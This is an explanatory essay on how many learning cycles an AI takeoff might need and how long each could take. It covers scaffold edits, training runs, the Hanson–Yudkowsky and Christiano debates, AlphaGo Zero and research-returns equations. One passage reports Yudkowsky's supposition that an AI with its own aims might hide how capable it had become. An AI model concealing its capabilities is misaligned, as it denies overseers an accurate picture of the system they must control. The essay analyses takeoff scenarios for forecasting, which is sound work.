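# How many learning cycles an AI takeoff would need, and how short they could be

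## What is a learning cycle, and how do cycles add up to a takeoff?

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. The usual proposal for how this could happen is a loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which are then more help in building the next ones. The length of a takeoff depends on how many rounds of the loop it needs and how long each round takes. Both numbers are hard to estimate, partly because different writers have different loops in mind.

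The mathematician I. J. Good made the founding argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that outdoes even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow, a phrase researchers still use. He didn't specify how many machines the series would contain or how long each would take to build.

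Researchers now call it recursive self-improvement when AI systems help make better AI systems, which then contribute more. They use "self" loosely. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies the term to an AI that improves its own files, to an AI that builds an entirely new system, to projects in which people still do almost all the work, and even to gains that soon fizzle out. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, treats self-improvement as a property of a whole research system, including its staff and computers. By this broad standard, self-improvement has begun. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them.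 That doesn't settle whether the loop is strong enough to sustain itself. Neither does rapid progress, which, as Burtsev points out, can also come from more compute, money or human effort.

An AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that determine its behaviour. A training run is the continuous computation that produces those weights. Post-training is further training of an existing model. In reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, the model attempts tasks and the training process adjusts the weights to favour whatever led to success. According to the second International AI Safety Report, quoted in the blog post *AI Safety* (2026), improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training.

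Compute is the computing power used to train models, run them and test ideas. Algorithmic efficiency describes how little computation it takes to reach a given level of capability. If a better training method gets a model to the same test scores with half the computation, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI development, estimates that algorithmic efficiency has recently grown about threefold a year, with a range from twofold to sixfold. In a software intelligence explosion, better algorithms, data and training methods would make AI progress accelerate without any more chips.

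### Five kinds of cycle

A learning cycle is one pass through the loop, from an AI system to a measurably better one. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time, a term he borrows from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. The gain per cycle is the factor by which one cycle improves the chosen measure of AI. These definitions don't specify what has to change during a cycle, and there are at least five candidates.

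The quickest cycle is an edit to the software around a model. Most models that do practical work run inside a layer of ordinary code, called a scaffold or harness, which passes instructions to the model, connects it to tools, stores its notes and controls when it runs again. An AI system can rewrite that code and start the new version at once, without changing the model. Ord puts such loops at the scale of seconds, though checking that the new version is better may take much longer.

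An experiment is slower, because a computation has to finish before anyone learns anything from it. A researcher (or an AI system doing a researcher's job) might change one part of the training method, train one small model with the change and one without, and compare the two. A trial on a tiny model can finish within hours, while one near full scale can take nearly as long as a full training run. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, says developers could implement and test some improvements to an existing model in a day. An experiment is only part of a cycle, and it completes one only if the idea works and the improvement goes into the system that does the later research. Many ideas fail, so there may be far fewer cycles than experiments.

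A round of post-training changes the weights of an existing model. Forethought gives a range of days to months for fine-tuning and similar work. It groups scaffolds with post-training because neither requires a new model, but editing a scaffold takes much less time because it involves no training.

Another cycle is the full training run, which produces a new model from scratch. Forethought estimates that it takes about three months and Chan and colleagues estimate three months or more, while Epoch AI sees economic reasons not to go beyond about nine. Ord distinguishes two ways AI could improve this cycle. It could make the process more efficient, which shortens the generation time, or it could make the process produce a more capable model, which raises the gain per cycle and may leave the generation time unchanged.

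A cycle also includes more than a training run. Burtsev measures the delay from when an AI system becomes more capable to when that improvement increases research productivity. This includes designing a successor, training it, testing it and introducing it into the research work. A laboratory with three-month training runs could therefore have a generation time of five or six months.

New chips are the slowest of the five. Forethought distinguishes improving chip technology from producing more chips. Factories can often start printing a new chip design without delay, but printing a useful stock takes many months and building a new factory takes years. Ord gives a timescale of decades for developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the light-based method that prints the finest circuit patterns on today's chips. These delays are one reason Chan and colleagues concentrate on software,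 where developers can use an improved system for further research almost immediately.

The five kinds of cycle run at the same time, some inside others. During a three-month training run, an AI system could in principle make about two thousand hour-long rounds of edits to its scaffold, or run ninety one-day experiments in a row. Someone counting rounds of edits would report thousands of cycles in a period when someone counting training runs would report one. The kinds of cycle also differ in how much they improve the system. Ord expects that an agent that keeps redesigning its own scaffold would make some improvements and then run out, because the underlying model stays the same. A cycle count and a generation time can be combined only if both refer to the same kind of cycle.

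### Adding the cycles up

Once the kind of cycle is clear, the arithmetic is simple. Let T₁ be the generation time of the first cycle, T₂ that of the second, and so on up to the last, Tₙ. The length L of the takeoff is their sum:

L = T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ

If every cycle takes the same time T, this simplifies to L = n × T. The table shows this case for four values of T. The first three are roughly as long as a round of scaffold edits, a quick experiment and a training run, and the fourth, two years, stands in for a generation of chips.

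| Generation time | 10 cycles | 100 cycles | 1,000 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 10 hours | about 4 days | about 6 weeks |
| One day | 10 days | a little over 3 months | about 2.7 years |
| Three months | 2.5 years | 25 years | 250 years |
| Two years | 20 years | 200 years | 2,000 years |

A thousand cycles can thus take six weeks or two millennia, depending on the kind of cycle. People in online forums often claim that a takeoff would need hundreds or thousands of cycles, but this tells us little about dates unless they specify which kind. The length of a cycle isn't enough to date a takeoff either, because the number of cycles also matters: a thousand one-day cycles take slightly longer than ten three-month cycles.

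Real cycles may differ in length. Suppose a takeoff consists of ten training cycles. The first five take three months each, and better methods then cut the remaining five to one month each. The takeoff lasts 20 months (15 plus 5), instead of the 30 it would have taken at three months per cycle.

Cycles can also overlap. Ord defines the generation time as the time it takes to go round the loop, and in his equations it is also the gap between the end of one cycle and the end of the next. The two are equal when each cycle starts as the previous one finishes. But a laboratory may begin work on a model before its predecessor is ready. New models then arrive at shorter intervals than each takes to develop, and each can benefit only from models that existed during its development. The gaps still add up to the right calendar time, but they don't each cover a full cycle in which the newest system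 helped to make the next.

It is also easy to confuse generation time with doubling time, the time in which some measure of AI doubles. Doubling time mixes the length of a cycle with its gain:

doubling time = generation time ÷ log₂(gain per cycle)

The logarithm counts how many doublings the gain contains. In Ord's example, a loop that doubles its input in one second has the same doubling time as a loop that quadruples it in two seconds. For a three-month training cycle, the doubling time is three months if each cycle doubles the measure, about 22 months if each cycle adds only 10 per cent, and less than one month if each cycle brings a tenfold gain. Even with tenfold gains, the laboratory still has to wait three months for each new model. The doubling time can therefore fall because each cycle produces a larger gain, even if cycles are not getting shorter.

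### What "fast" and "slow" mean

The best-known classification of takeoffs is by duration. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked how long it would take to get from a human-level machine to one vastly more intelligent than all of humanity combined. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to that part of the book, a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. The takeoff is timed from human level, which need not coincide with what Bostrom calls the crossover, the point beyond which a system's own actions are the main source of its further improvement.

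Other writers divide the scale differently. The reference entry on takeoff at the forum LessWrong defines a "soft" takeoff as one that lasts years or decades and a "hard" one as one that lasts minutes, days or months. A six-month takeoff would therefore be hard by that definition and moderate by Bostrom's.

Speed can also mean speed relative to earlier progress. Chan and colleagues, for example, define an intelligence explosion as an acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. In Ord's simple example, research runs ten times as fast as it would with humans alone, so each year brings a decade of progress. The length of the takeoff then depends on how much progress is needed. If unaided human research would need 200 years to get from human-level AI to superintelligence, a tenfold acceleration would still mean a 20-year takeoff, which is slow in calendar time. If the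 distance were small, AI could cover it in weeks without any acceleration.

A third usage defines takeoff speed by economic growth. Barnett (2020), in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, collected the definitions then in use, including one from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and fast if the one-year doubling comes without an earlier four-year doubling. Even a slow takeoff would mean growth of about 19 per cent a year, several times the world economy's growth rate in recent decades.

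Fast progress is also different from discontinuous progress. Barnett uses the researcher Katja Grace's definition of a discontinuity, which is an advance well above what past progress would have led people to expect. She measures its size in years of progress at the old rate. If a test score had risen by 5 points a year and one new model added 50 points, that would be a discontinuity of about ten years. Barnett calls a takeoff continuous when it roughly follows the extrapolation from past progress. Some of his readers objected to the word, since a curve can be continuous and still be extremely steep. It can also be unclear which past period to extrapolate from. Technology advanced much faster in the nineteenth century than in the eighteenth, so a forecaster in 1800 who relied on the previous hundred years would have badly underestimated the progress to come.

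Because cycles are separate events, capability rises in steps even without a discontinuity. Ord compares this with the howl of a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, which may sound smooth to a listener. With training runs, each step lasts months and is easy to see. Ten training runs, three months apart and each doubling some measure of AI, would multiply that measure about a thousandfold in two and a half years without any step standing out from the others. A single model that brought ten years of ordinary progress at once would be a large discontinuity, but if no improvement followed for a decade, AI would end up no further ahead than the old trend would have taken it.

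## Why have some expected a takeoff within days and others over decades?

The best-known dispute about takeoff speed, between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, began on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008. They debated again in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011, and Hanson added another post in 2014, according to the online guide *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Their e-book collects the main texts. They called a sudden takeoff "foom". *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes a passage in which an AI that has gone foom can quickly produce technical advances that would take humans decades.

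Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed mainly about how quickly it would get to that point. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later account of the dispute, puts Yudkowsky's estimate at anything from a few hours to a few years, depending on when one starts counting. Hanson expected it to take decades.

### Reinvested intelligence

Yudkowsky made his case in the essay "Hard Takeoff" (2008) and in a longer report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He argued that scientists have always used their discoveries to make further discoveries, but their brains have stayed much the same. An AI that designs a better AI also improves the designer, which can then use its extra intelligence to design a still better AI.

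He compared this with a nuclear pile. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The reaction dies out if each neutron leads on average to fewer than one new neutron, and grows if it leads to more than one. At an average of 0.99, a thousand neutrons dwindle to almost nothing within a thousand rounds, while at 1.01 they multiply about twenty-thousandfold. By analogy, AI could contribute to AI research for years without much effect and then, after one more modest improvement, start a self-sustaining process.

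How fast the reaction in a nuclear pile grows also depends on cycle length. Some neutrons emerge only seconds after an atom has split. While the reaction needs these late neutrons to keep growing, it grows slowly enough for operators to control. Once the immediate neutrons are enough on their own, a state physicists call prompt critical, the reaction can double many times in a second. An AI laboratory that relies on three-month training runs is like the slower reaction, because even if every run more than justifies the effort, progress can't come faster than the runs. For a takeoff within days, some quicker cycle, such as editing the software around a model, would have to be productive enough to sustain the process without waiting for a new model.

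The comparison is weaker on another point, because neutrons are interchangeable, while each improvement to an AI may be harder to find than the last. Suppose that researchers invent a drug that raises their IQ by five points, but inventing the next drug requires an IQ ten points above where they started. The series stops after the first drug because the feedback is too weak to sustain it.

Critics also doubted that such a loop could run for long. A 2013 commentary on the e-book at the economics site Econlib argued that very intelligent people don't become more intelligent over time, even if they study intelligence all their lives, and that real self-reinforcing processes eventually level off. The first point has limited force because an AI system could edit its software and test changes on a copy, which people can't do with their brains. The second is sound, but it doesn't establish how high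 the process would go before leveling off, since even the chain reaction in a bomb levels off once it has blown the fuel apart.

Yudkowsky's best-known illustration, from the 2013 report, is an imagined argument with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected computer chips to keep improving at their usual rate even after machines had overtaken people. Yudkowsky asked him to picture minds that run a million times faster than human ones, and whether they would still need a year and a half to produce the next generation of chips. Such minds would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds and cover the time from Socrates to Turing in less than a day. If thinking were the only input, they would need about 47 seconds to produce the new chips.

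The example shows that historical rates of progress aren't fixed, since they depend on how much thought people were able to put in. It doesn't show that the new time would be 47 seconds, because at such speeds other inputs would take up most of the time, as Astral Codex Ten notes. If a tenth of the original year and a half was spent waiting for factories, the next generation would still take almost two months. Yudkowsky expected AI to gain more from better thinking than from faster thinking, and better thinking could reduce the number of experiments or factory trials. Much of his disagreement with Hanson was about how far it could do so.

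Another argument for a fast takeoff rests on an overhang, a stock of unused resources that an AI could exploit as soon as it became good enough. The LessWrong entry *AI Takeoff* lists overhangs among Yudkowsky's reasons. If the first human-level AI used only a thousandth of the world's suitable computers, it could expand a thousandfold without new chips. A takeoff could then be quick even if recursive self-improvement contributed little, but the expansion would end when the spare computers ran out.

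### Many small contributions

Hanson expected AI to develop as industry did in the Industrial Revolution, through many improvements by different people and firms, each useful to the others. Better gears helped engineers build steam engines, steam engines made railways possible, and each invention gave other inventors something to work with. Industry transformed the world over many decades, and no single workshop outpaced everyone else through its own inventions. A single AI system that improved itself in isolation would miss most of the improvements made by others.

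He also thought that the first human-level AIs would be uploads, detailed copies of human brains running on computers. Machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain scanning, so this part of his forecast looks unlikely, but the argument about many contributions doesn't depend on uploads coming first.

Some evidence from game programs supports him. In 2015 a program beat leading human players at Arimaa, a board game designed to be easy for people and hard for computers. A reader of Overcoming Bias pointed to a paper that broke down the program's improvement over the previous year. The program had gained around 400 points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, and a lead of that size means winning about ten games out of eleven. No single idea was decisive. A couple of changes added about 80 points each, a few added 25 to 35, and many smaller ones made up the rest.

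But all of this happened in one program within a year. Progress made up of many small steps is slow only if the steps are slow or have to come from many different places. A laboratory with thousands of automated researchers might find hundreds of small improvements in a month without help from the wider economy. Hanson's argument is more convincing where the contributions have to come from outside the laboratory, as with new chips, electricity, or knowledge that exists only in other industries.

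Both men also made many side predictions, which people have since tried to score. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* concludes that Hanson probably did a little better, and that a reader who weighs the topics differently could call it a draw or a clear win for Hanson. One point in Hanson's favour is that modern AI relies heavily on material produced by humans. A point for Yudkowsky is that developers mostly train new systems from scratch and reuse little from one another's. Yudkowsky believes events have gone further in his direction than even he expected, because simple designs achieved so much when given more computing power. These predictions concern the period before a takeoff, so a good record on them is only indirect evidence about how fast the takeoff would be.

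### An argument from counting cycles

In 2016 two participants in an online discussion considered how long a takeoff would take by counting learning cycles. The first argued that a cycle takes hours or days, not milliseconds, and that a takeoff would need at least hundreds or thousands of cycles. He concluded that AI would need a long time, by human standards, to become superintelligent.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, which allow anything from about four days (a hundred one-hour cycles) to about 2.7 years (a thousand one-day cycles). Most people would call four days extremely fast, and even 2.7 years is short compared with the decades Hanson had in mind. Since the participant gave the number of cycles as a minimum, he could still have been right: ten thousand one-day cycles would take 27 years. But the argument then depends entirely on the high number of cycles, and he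 offered no calculation for it. He said that explaining it would require a long introduction to the design of AI systems.

Sceptics in the same discussion raised the better objection that the fast view leaves out failed attempts. Some changes make a system worse, and a few could damage it so badly that it can't repair itself, so each change needs testing. If nine out of ten changes fail and each test takes a day, a hundred successful changes require about a thousand days of testing. An AI that ran ten tests at once could cut this to a hundred days, if it had enough computers and the changes didn't depend on one another.

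The second participant asked whether by a cycle the first meant the complete training of a new system from nothing, comparable to a human childhood, or something smaller. He suggested estimating the number of cycles from a field in which AI had already caught up with people. He said machine vision had needed "not many" full rounds of experiment, because it reached roughly human level soon after powerful enough hardware became available. He added that the brain seems to use much the same learning mechanism for vision as for everything else, so other abilities might come as easily.

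This estimate starts counting too late. Researchers had worked on neural networks for vision since at least the 1980s, and they had settled many questions about how to build and train them by the time fast hardware arrived. The estimate counts only the successful rounds after that point, so it also omits the time spent on failed experiments. The example does support the narrower claim that progress can be very quick once the right method exists and only computing power is missing. An AI that had to find new methods would have to repeat some of the earlier, slower work.

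He also argued that the number of cycles might hardly matter. Once a human-level system could run on a single graphics chip, its owners could run it a hundred times faster on a supercomputer, or make a million copies. At a hundred times human speed, a year of thought takes less than four days, so on this view the AI could reach superhuman performance almost at once, before it had improved its own design. It would then quickly design the next generation.

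The argument depends on a large supply of spare hardware, and the participants disagreed about whether there would be any. One side reckoned that a leading graphics chip of the time could do less than one calculation per neuron every hundredth of a second. They thought a human-level system would fill the largest supercomputers, leaving it no room to expand. The other side counted the signals that pass between neurons. With about 100 trillion connections, each active roughly once every four seconds, the brain handles some 25 trillion signals a second, which would be within the range of a few such chips. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* later put the brain at about a thousand trillion operations a second. That estimate is much higher, but one H100, an Nvidia chip introduced in 2022, can do about that many. The owner of a million chips can run a million copies of a human-level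 AI if each copy needs one chip, but only one copy if it needs a million.

The argument also assumes that research speeds up in proportion to thinking. A million copies can consider a million ideas, but they share the same computers for their experiments, and many experiments can't start until earlier ones have finished. Running more copies is also easier than making each one faster, because a chip can handle many requests at once, while a language model has to produce each answer piece by piece.

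### What AlphaGo Zero showed

In October 2017, the AI laboratory DeepMind gave both sides of the dispute a new case to interpret when it presented AlphaGo Zero. Its predecessor, AlphaGo, had learned the board game Go partly from 160,000 games between human players. AlphaGo Zero started from random moves and learned by playing against itself, without any human games. Within three days it surpassed the skill humans had accumulated over centuries.

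The program learned by repeatedly playing against itself. The rules determined who won each game, and the training process then adjusted the network to predict the winner better and to favour stronger moves. The adjusted network played the next games at a higher level, so it always had an opponent of its own strength and new games to learn from. This is one of the clearest cases of an AI system producing the experience it needs to improve.

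Yudkowsky took the progress in computer Go to mean that something resembling a foom didn't require self-improvement. In the 2008 debate, he had relied mainly on what happens when an AI works on its own design. Within about two years, Go programs went from never seriously threatening a professional to playing far above any human. That gain followed changes by researchers, rather than by the AI itself, that improved and simplified the design.

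Hanson didn't accept that AlphaGo Zero supported Yudkowsky's predictions. He had already responded on Overcoming Bias to a similar claim about earlier Go programs. In his view, general intelligence depends on a large collection of tools. One excellent tool can appear suddenly and outperform people at its own task while most of the others remain unbuilt, so a superhuman Go program is consistent with this view.

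The three days cover only AlphaGo Zero's training run, which improved its play but not the algorithm by which it learned. People designed that algorithm, building on several years of work on AlphaGo and a much longer history of research into neural networks and game programs. The full cycle of AI research, from one design to a better one, took many months. Someone who uses AlphaGo Zero to argue for a takeoff within days has to assume that an AI could shorten the design work as much as self-play shortened the practice.

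Go also has unusually good feedback. The rules are fixed, a computer can play a game very quickly, and the winner is always clear. Yudkowsky granted that Go is a closed system, but noted that people had still needed centuries to master it. He also anticipated the objection that fast thinking alone can't supply many facts about the real world. The speed of a takeoff depends heavily on whether AI research provides feedback as good as Go's. It does in part, since a computer can measure whether a new training method improves test results. But each measurement requires training a model, which takes far longer than a game of Go, and a model that does better on tests isn't always a more capable researcher.

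The original AlphaGo suggests a more cautious estimate of what speed can do. A participant in the 2016 discussion estimated that a professional player aged thirty has spent about 40,000 hours on the game and seen between 100,000 and a million games. AlphaGo trained on a number of human games within that range, so it didn't need much more human material than a person would. It went through the material perhaps a hundred times faster, which would reduce 40,000 hours to a little over two weeks. On this estimate, AlphaGo's advantage came mainly from speed, which helps most in subjects where the experience already exists or a computer can generate it.

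### Gradual, but not necessarily long

After Hanson, the main defender of gradual takeoff was the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who set out his case in 2018 and debated it with Yudkowsky in late 2021. He expects a slow takeoff, which he defines as a four-year doubling of world output before the first one-year doubling. According to Astral Codex Ten, he gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

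Christiano reasons from how technologies usually develop. If engineers can build a remarkable machine this year, they could probably have built a slightly worse one last year, and it would still have been valuable. The same applies to self-improvement, so some AI will be mediocre at it before any AI is great at it. The mediocre AI will already be speeding up research when the great one arrives, so AI progress will already be fast and the great one will have less of an advantage over its predecessors. On this account, the loop starts gradually, with people doing most of the work in the early cycles and progressively less in later ones.

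Christiano expected the crucial period to last only a few years, with the world changing very quickly throughout, though this view has often been mistaken for a prediction that there will be plenty of time. His criterion sets a minimum of five years from the start of the four-year doubling to the end of the first one-year doubling. That is far longer than a few days but much shorter than the decades Hanson expected.

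Yudkowsky replied that progress can be smooth by one measure and abrupt in its effects. If an AI's ability tripled every year, a rise from 5 to 15 on a scale where 100 is the human average might lead to a paper in a minor journal, but a rise from 66 to 200 would transform society. He also doubted that there would be an economic warning. Governments may delay the use of moderately capable AI, as they have with self-driving cars, and an AI with its own aims might hide how capable it had become. Either could keep output from doubling early, but neither implies that the underlying research would move any faster.

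His deeper disagreement was about general intelligence itself, and he argued from evolution. Chimpanzees have more neurons than monkeys by about the same factor as humans have more than chimpanzees. The first increase brought modest gains, while the second brought language, mathematics and nuclear weapons. AI might likewise improve for years in ways that matter little and then cross a similar threshold. Astral Codex Ten translates this into a timescale for AI, using a comparison it admits is very forced. Humans and chimpanzees are separated by about seven million years, out of roughly 500 million years of complex animal life. The same fraction of AI's history since the 1950s is about one year.

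Christiano answered that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not for skill at science or technology, so a small change could release abilities that had been left undeveloped. AI companies work directly on usefulness, and if a simple change made their systems ten times more useful, they would probably have found it already. This is a good reason not to infer a timetable from human evolution, but it doesn't prove that no such change exists, because companies can overlook things. Yudkowsky partly granted the point, since developers were already aiming at generality with systems such as the language model GPT-3. But he called the generality they had achieved shallow, and he didn't think anyone could infer from it that usefulness would rise smoothly to human level.

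In *On Discontinuous and Fast Takeoff*, niplav (2024) makes a more technical objection to gradualism. An algorithm that is 99 per cent finished usually doesn't work at all, so a new method for self-improvement could go from useless to powerful in a day. But researchers would go on using older methods until then, so the size of the jump depends on how much better the new method is than the best existing one. niplav acknowledges that many surprising algorithms are faster only for problems too large to arise in practice. Mathematicians have found a series of theoretically faster methods for matrix multiplication, a basic operation in AI, but only an early one, by Volker Strassen, is used in practice.

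### Seed AI and deep learning

When Yudkowsky first argued for a fast takeoff, he had in mind what he called a seed AI, a program written to understand and change its own source code. It would rewrite inefficient or badly designed parts of itself and run the improved version, which could then find further improvements. A cycle of minutes or hours is plausible for such a program, since nothing in the process requires months of computation.

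Today's leading AI systems are built with deep learning, in which a training process sets billions of weights that no person has written or fully understands. Their abilities are spread across these weights rather than divided into modules that a programmer could replace one at a time. An AI trying to improve its own reasoning would therefore have no obvious line of code to edit. It could design a better training method, but to benefit fully it would have to train a successor, at a cost of millions or billions of dollars. The pace of self-improvement would then depend on how long training runs take. Critics of the fast view conclude that the main argument for it no longer holds, and that those who held it because of seed AI should now be less confident.

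Defenders reply that the argument was about code, and that deep learning still uses plenty of it. The weights are like a compiled program, which a computer can run but people can hardly read. The training program that produces them is ordinary source code, and an AI could rewrite it. An AI could also make calculations run faster on existing chips, write itself better tools, or improve the instructions it works from, all without training a new model. These cycles are shorter, but whether they could produce a takeoff depends on how much improvement they offer before the underlying model becomes the limit. More efficient calculations, for example, could help a great deal at first but soon reach the limits of the hardware.

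Yudkowsky later changed part of his account. He said that AI systems had become general with surprisingly simple designs, and that more computing power alone might take them past human level without recursive self-improvement. This made it more plausible to him that AI could stay above human level for a while without becoming superintelligent, so superintelligence would not necessarily follow within days of human-level AI.

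*Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, by an engineer with a background in deep learning and chip programming, concludes that a fast takeoff is possible but unlikely. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain with a view to AI safety, takes the possibility more seriously. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) he describes the classic scenario, in which a small team with very little computing power builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months. He doesn't endorse every detail, but finds the scenario much more credible than most of his colleagues do, because the human cortex seems to run one fairly uniform learning algorithm. He regards that algorithm as the main source of human intelligence and thinks AI researchers might one day discover it. Such an algorithm might learn with far less computation than current models need, in which case the length of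 today's training runs would be a poor guide to the length of its learning cycles.

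## How many cycles would it take to reach superintelligence?

The number of cycles depends on how much AI has to improve and how much each cycle adds. If some measure of AI has to grow by a factor F, and each cycle multiplies it by G, the number of cycles n is:

n = log F ÷ log G

A thousandfold improvement takes about ten cycles if each one doubles the measure, and about 700 if each one adds 1 per cent.

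### How far is there to go?

Researchers usually express the distance to superintelligence in terms of algorithmic efficiency, because it is easier to measure than intelligence. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) estimates that, once AI research is fully automated, training could become 6 to 16 orders of magnitude more efficient before reaching its limits.

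They first compare AI with people, estimating that a human brain does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 10²⁴ in thirty years of learning. They suppose that training the first AI able to do all AI research will take about 10²⁸ operations, ten thousand times as many. Matching the efficiency of human learning would therefore be an improvement of about four orders of magnitude, though they allow for two to six.

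Davidson and Houlden then add four to ten orders of magnitude for ways of learning more efficiently than people do. They estimate a factor of 3 to 10 from spending all the learning time on relevant material, which an AI could do, while a human expert also learns poetry and history. Better teaching material might add a factor of 3 to 300. The largest factor, 10 to 100,000, comes from giving the learner much more to study. By a rule that AI developers use to balance a model's size against its training data, the brain gets far too little experience for its number of connections. Together, these factors multiply to as much as 14 orders of magnitude, but Davidson and Houlden lowered the upper estimate to ten because some of them may overlap.

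They acknowledge that much of this is guesswork. The largest recorded gain they cite is a hundredfold rise in training efficiency over three years, for models about as capable as GPT-2, a language model from 2019. A gain of even six orders of magnitude would be ten thousand times larger.

The table gives the approximate number of cycles for both ends of their range and for a middle case of ten orders of magnitude.

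| Gain per cycle | 6 orders of magnitude | 10 orders of magnitude | 16 orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 1,400 | 2,300 | 3,700 |
| 5 per cent | 280 | 470 | 760 |
| Doubling | 20 | 33 | 53 |
| Tenfold | 6 | 10 | 16 |

The number of cycles depends much more on the gain per cycle than on the distance. Going from 6 to 16 orders of magnitude less than triples the number, while going from tenfold gains to 1 per cent gains multiplies it by more than 200. In the 2016 discussion, one participant expected at least hundreds of cycles and the other thought "not many" might be enough. Both could have been right if they meant different kinds of cycle. For example, a new model ten times as efficient as its predecessor may combine about 230 improvements of 1 per cent each.

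Epoch AI estimates that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, which would mean a gain of about 32 per cent per three-month training cycle. At that rate, the middle case would take 84 cycles, or 21 years. A single technique can bring a much larger gain. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites an analysis of techniques applied after a model's main training, in which one technique often improves results in a particular area as much as five times the training computation would, and occasionally as much as a hundred times. With a fivefold gain in every cycle, the middle case would take only 14 cycles. But a technique that helps with mathematics may do nothing for other subjects, and the gains from two techniques that fix the same weakness don't add together.

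More efficient training also doesn't always produce a more intelligent model, because a laboratory can use it to make an equally capable model more cheaply instead. According to Forethought, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was mostly a faster and cheaper version of GPT-3.5, while GPT-4 was a more capable successor.

Nobody knows how much efficiency superintelligence would require, or whether efficiency alone would be enough. Davidson and Houlden give a rough estimate in a footnote for an AI researcher whose lead over the best human expert is twice that expert's lead over a typical colleague at an AI company. They put this about six orders of magnitude of efficiency beyond full automation, relying on another researcher's guess about how extra computation translates into a higher rank within a profession. They suppose superintelligence in every intellectual field might take another four. The total of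 ten happens to match the middle case, but both figures are guesses.

### When improvements get harder to find

The table assumes that every cycle brings the same gain. If gains shrink, even an unlimited number of cycles may not be enough. Suppose the first cycle improves efficiency by 5 per cent, and each later gain is 1 per cent smaller than the one before, so that the second is 4.95 per cent and the third about 4.9. The total improvement approaches 140-fold but never exceeds it, so no number of cycles would make the system a thousand times as efficient.

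Gains tend to shrink because researchers find the easy improvements first. In a software intelligence explosion, however, there would be an opposing effect, because the same chips can run more AI researchers as AI becomes more efficient. Forethought uses a toy model to show how the two effects interact.

If one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough new ideas to double the efficiency of such AIs, then after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Each doubling takes 50% longer than the last because the number of papers required triples while the number of researchers only doubles.

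Now suppose that the second doubling takes only three papers and the third four and a half. Improvements still get harder to find, but the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. The first doubling takes 2 months, the second 1.5 and the third a little over 1.1, each three-quarters as long as the one before. An endless series of these doublings would take eight months in total, at which point the toy model contains infinitely many researchers. In the case between these two outcomes, each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last, so every doubling takes two months.

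Diminishing returns are therefore compatible with accelerating progress. They stop the acceleration only if the work needed for each doubling more than doubles.

### The research equation

Economists describe the same competition with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain economic growth:

dA/dt = c × L^λ × A^(1−β)

When researchers apply it to AI, A is usually algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast that efficiency rises. L is the amount of research labour. The constant c covers everything that stays fixed, including the supply of chips.

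The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.6, doubling them makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. Ord calls this the stepping-on-toes effect in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder new ideas become to find as A rises, which he calls the fishing-out effect.

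Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, the proportion by which efficiency rises in a given time:

growth rate = c × L^λ × A^(−β)

If β is 1 and the number of researchers, L, stays the same, the growth rate halves every time efficiency, A, doubles. Keeping the growth rate constant requires a growing number of researchers, because L^λ has to rise in proportion to A^β. Each time the workforce doubles, efficiency then grows by a factor of 2^(λ/β). The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

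After full automation, AI systems supply the labour. On a fixed stock of chips, AIs that need half as much computation can work in twice the numbers, so L is proportional to A. Substituting A for L gives:

growth rate = constant × A^(λ−β)

The growth rate now rises with efficiency if λ is larger than β, that is, if r is above 1. In the toy model, r is about 0.6 in the version that slows down and about 1.7 in the version that accelerates.

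Values above 1 are not unusual in themselves. Forethought gives a historical value of about 7 for computer hardware, though this may be too high. Hardware hasn't had runaway growth because better chips didn't lead to more chip designers. The equation produces runaway growth only if improvements in A also increase the number of researchers.

How sharply progress accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β, which can vary even when their ratio stays the same. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). The growth rate therefore doubles after every N doublings of efficiency, where:

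N = 1 ÷ (λ−β)

If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, r is 1.5 and N is 5. If λ is 1.2 and β is 0.8, r is still 1.5, but N is only 2.5.

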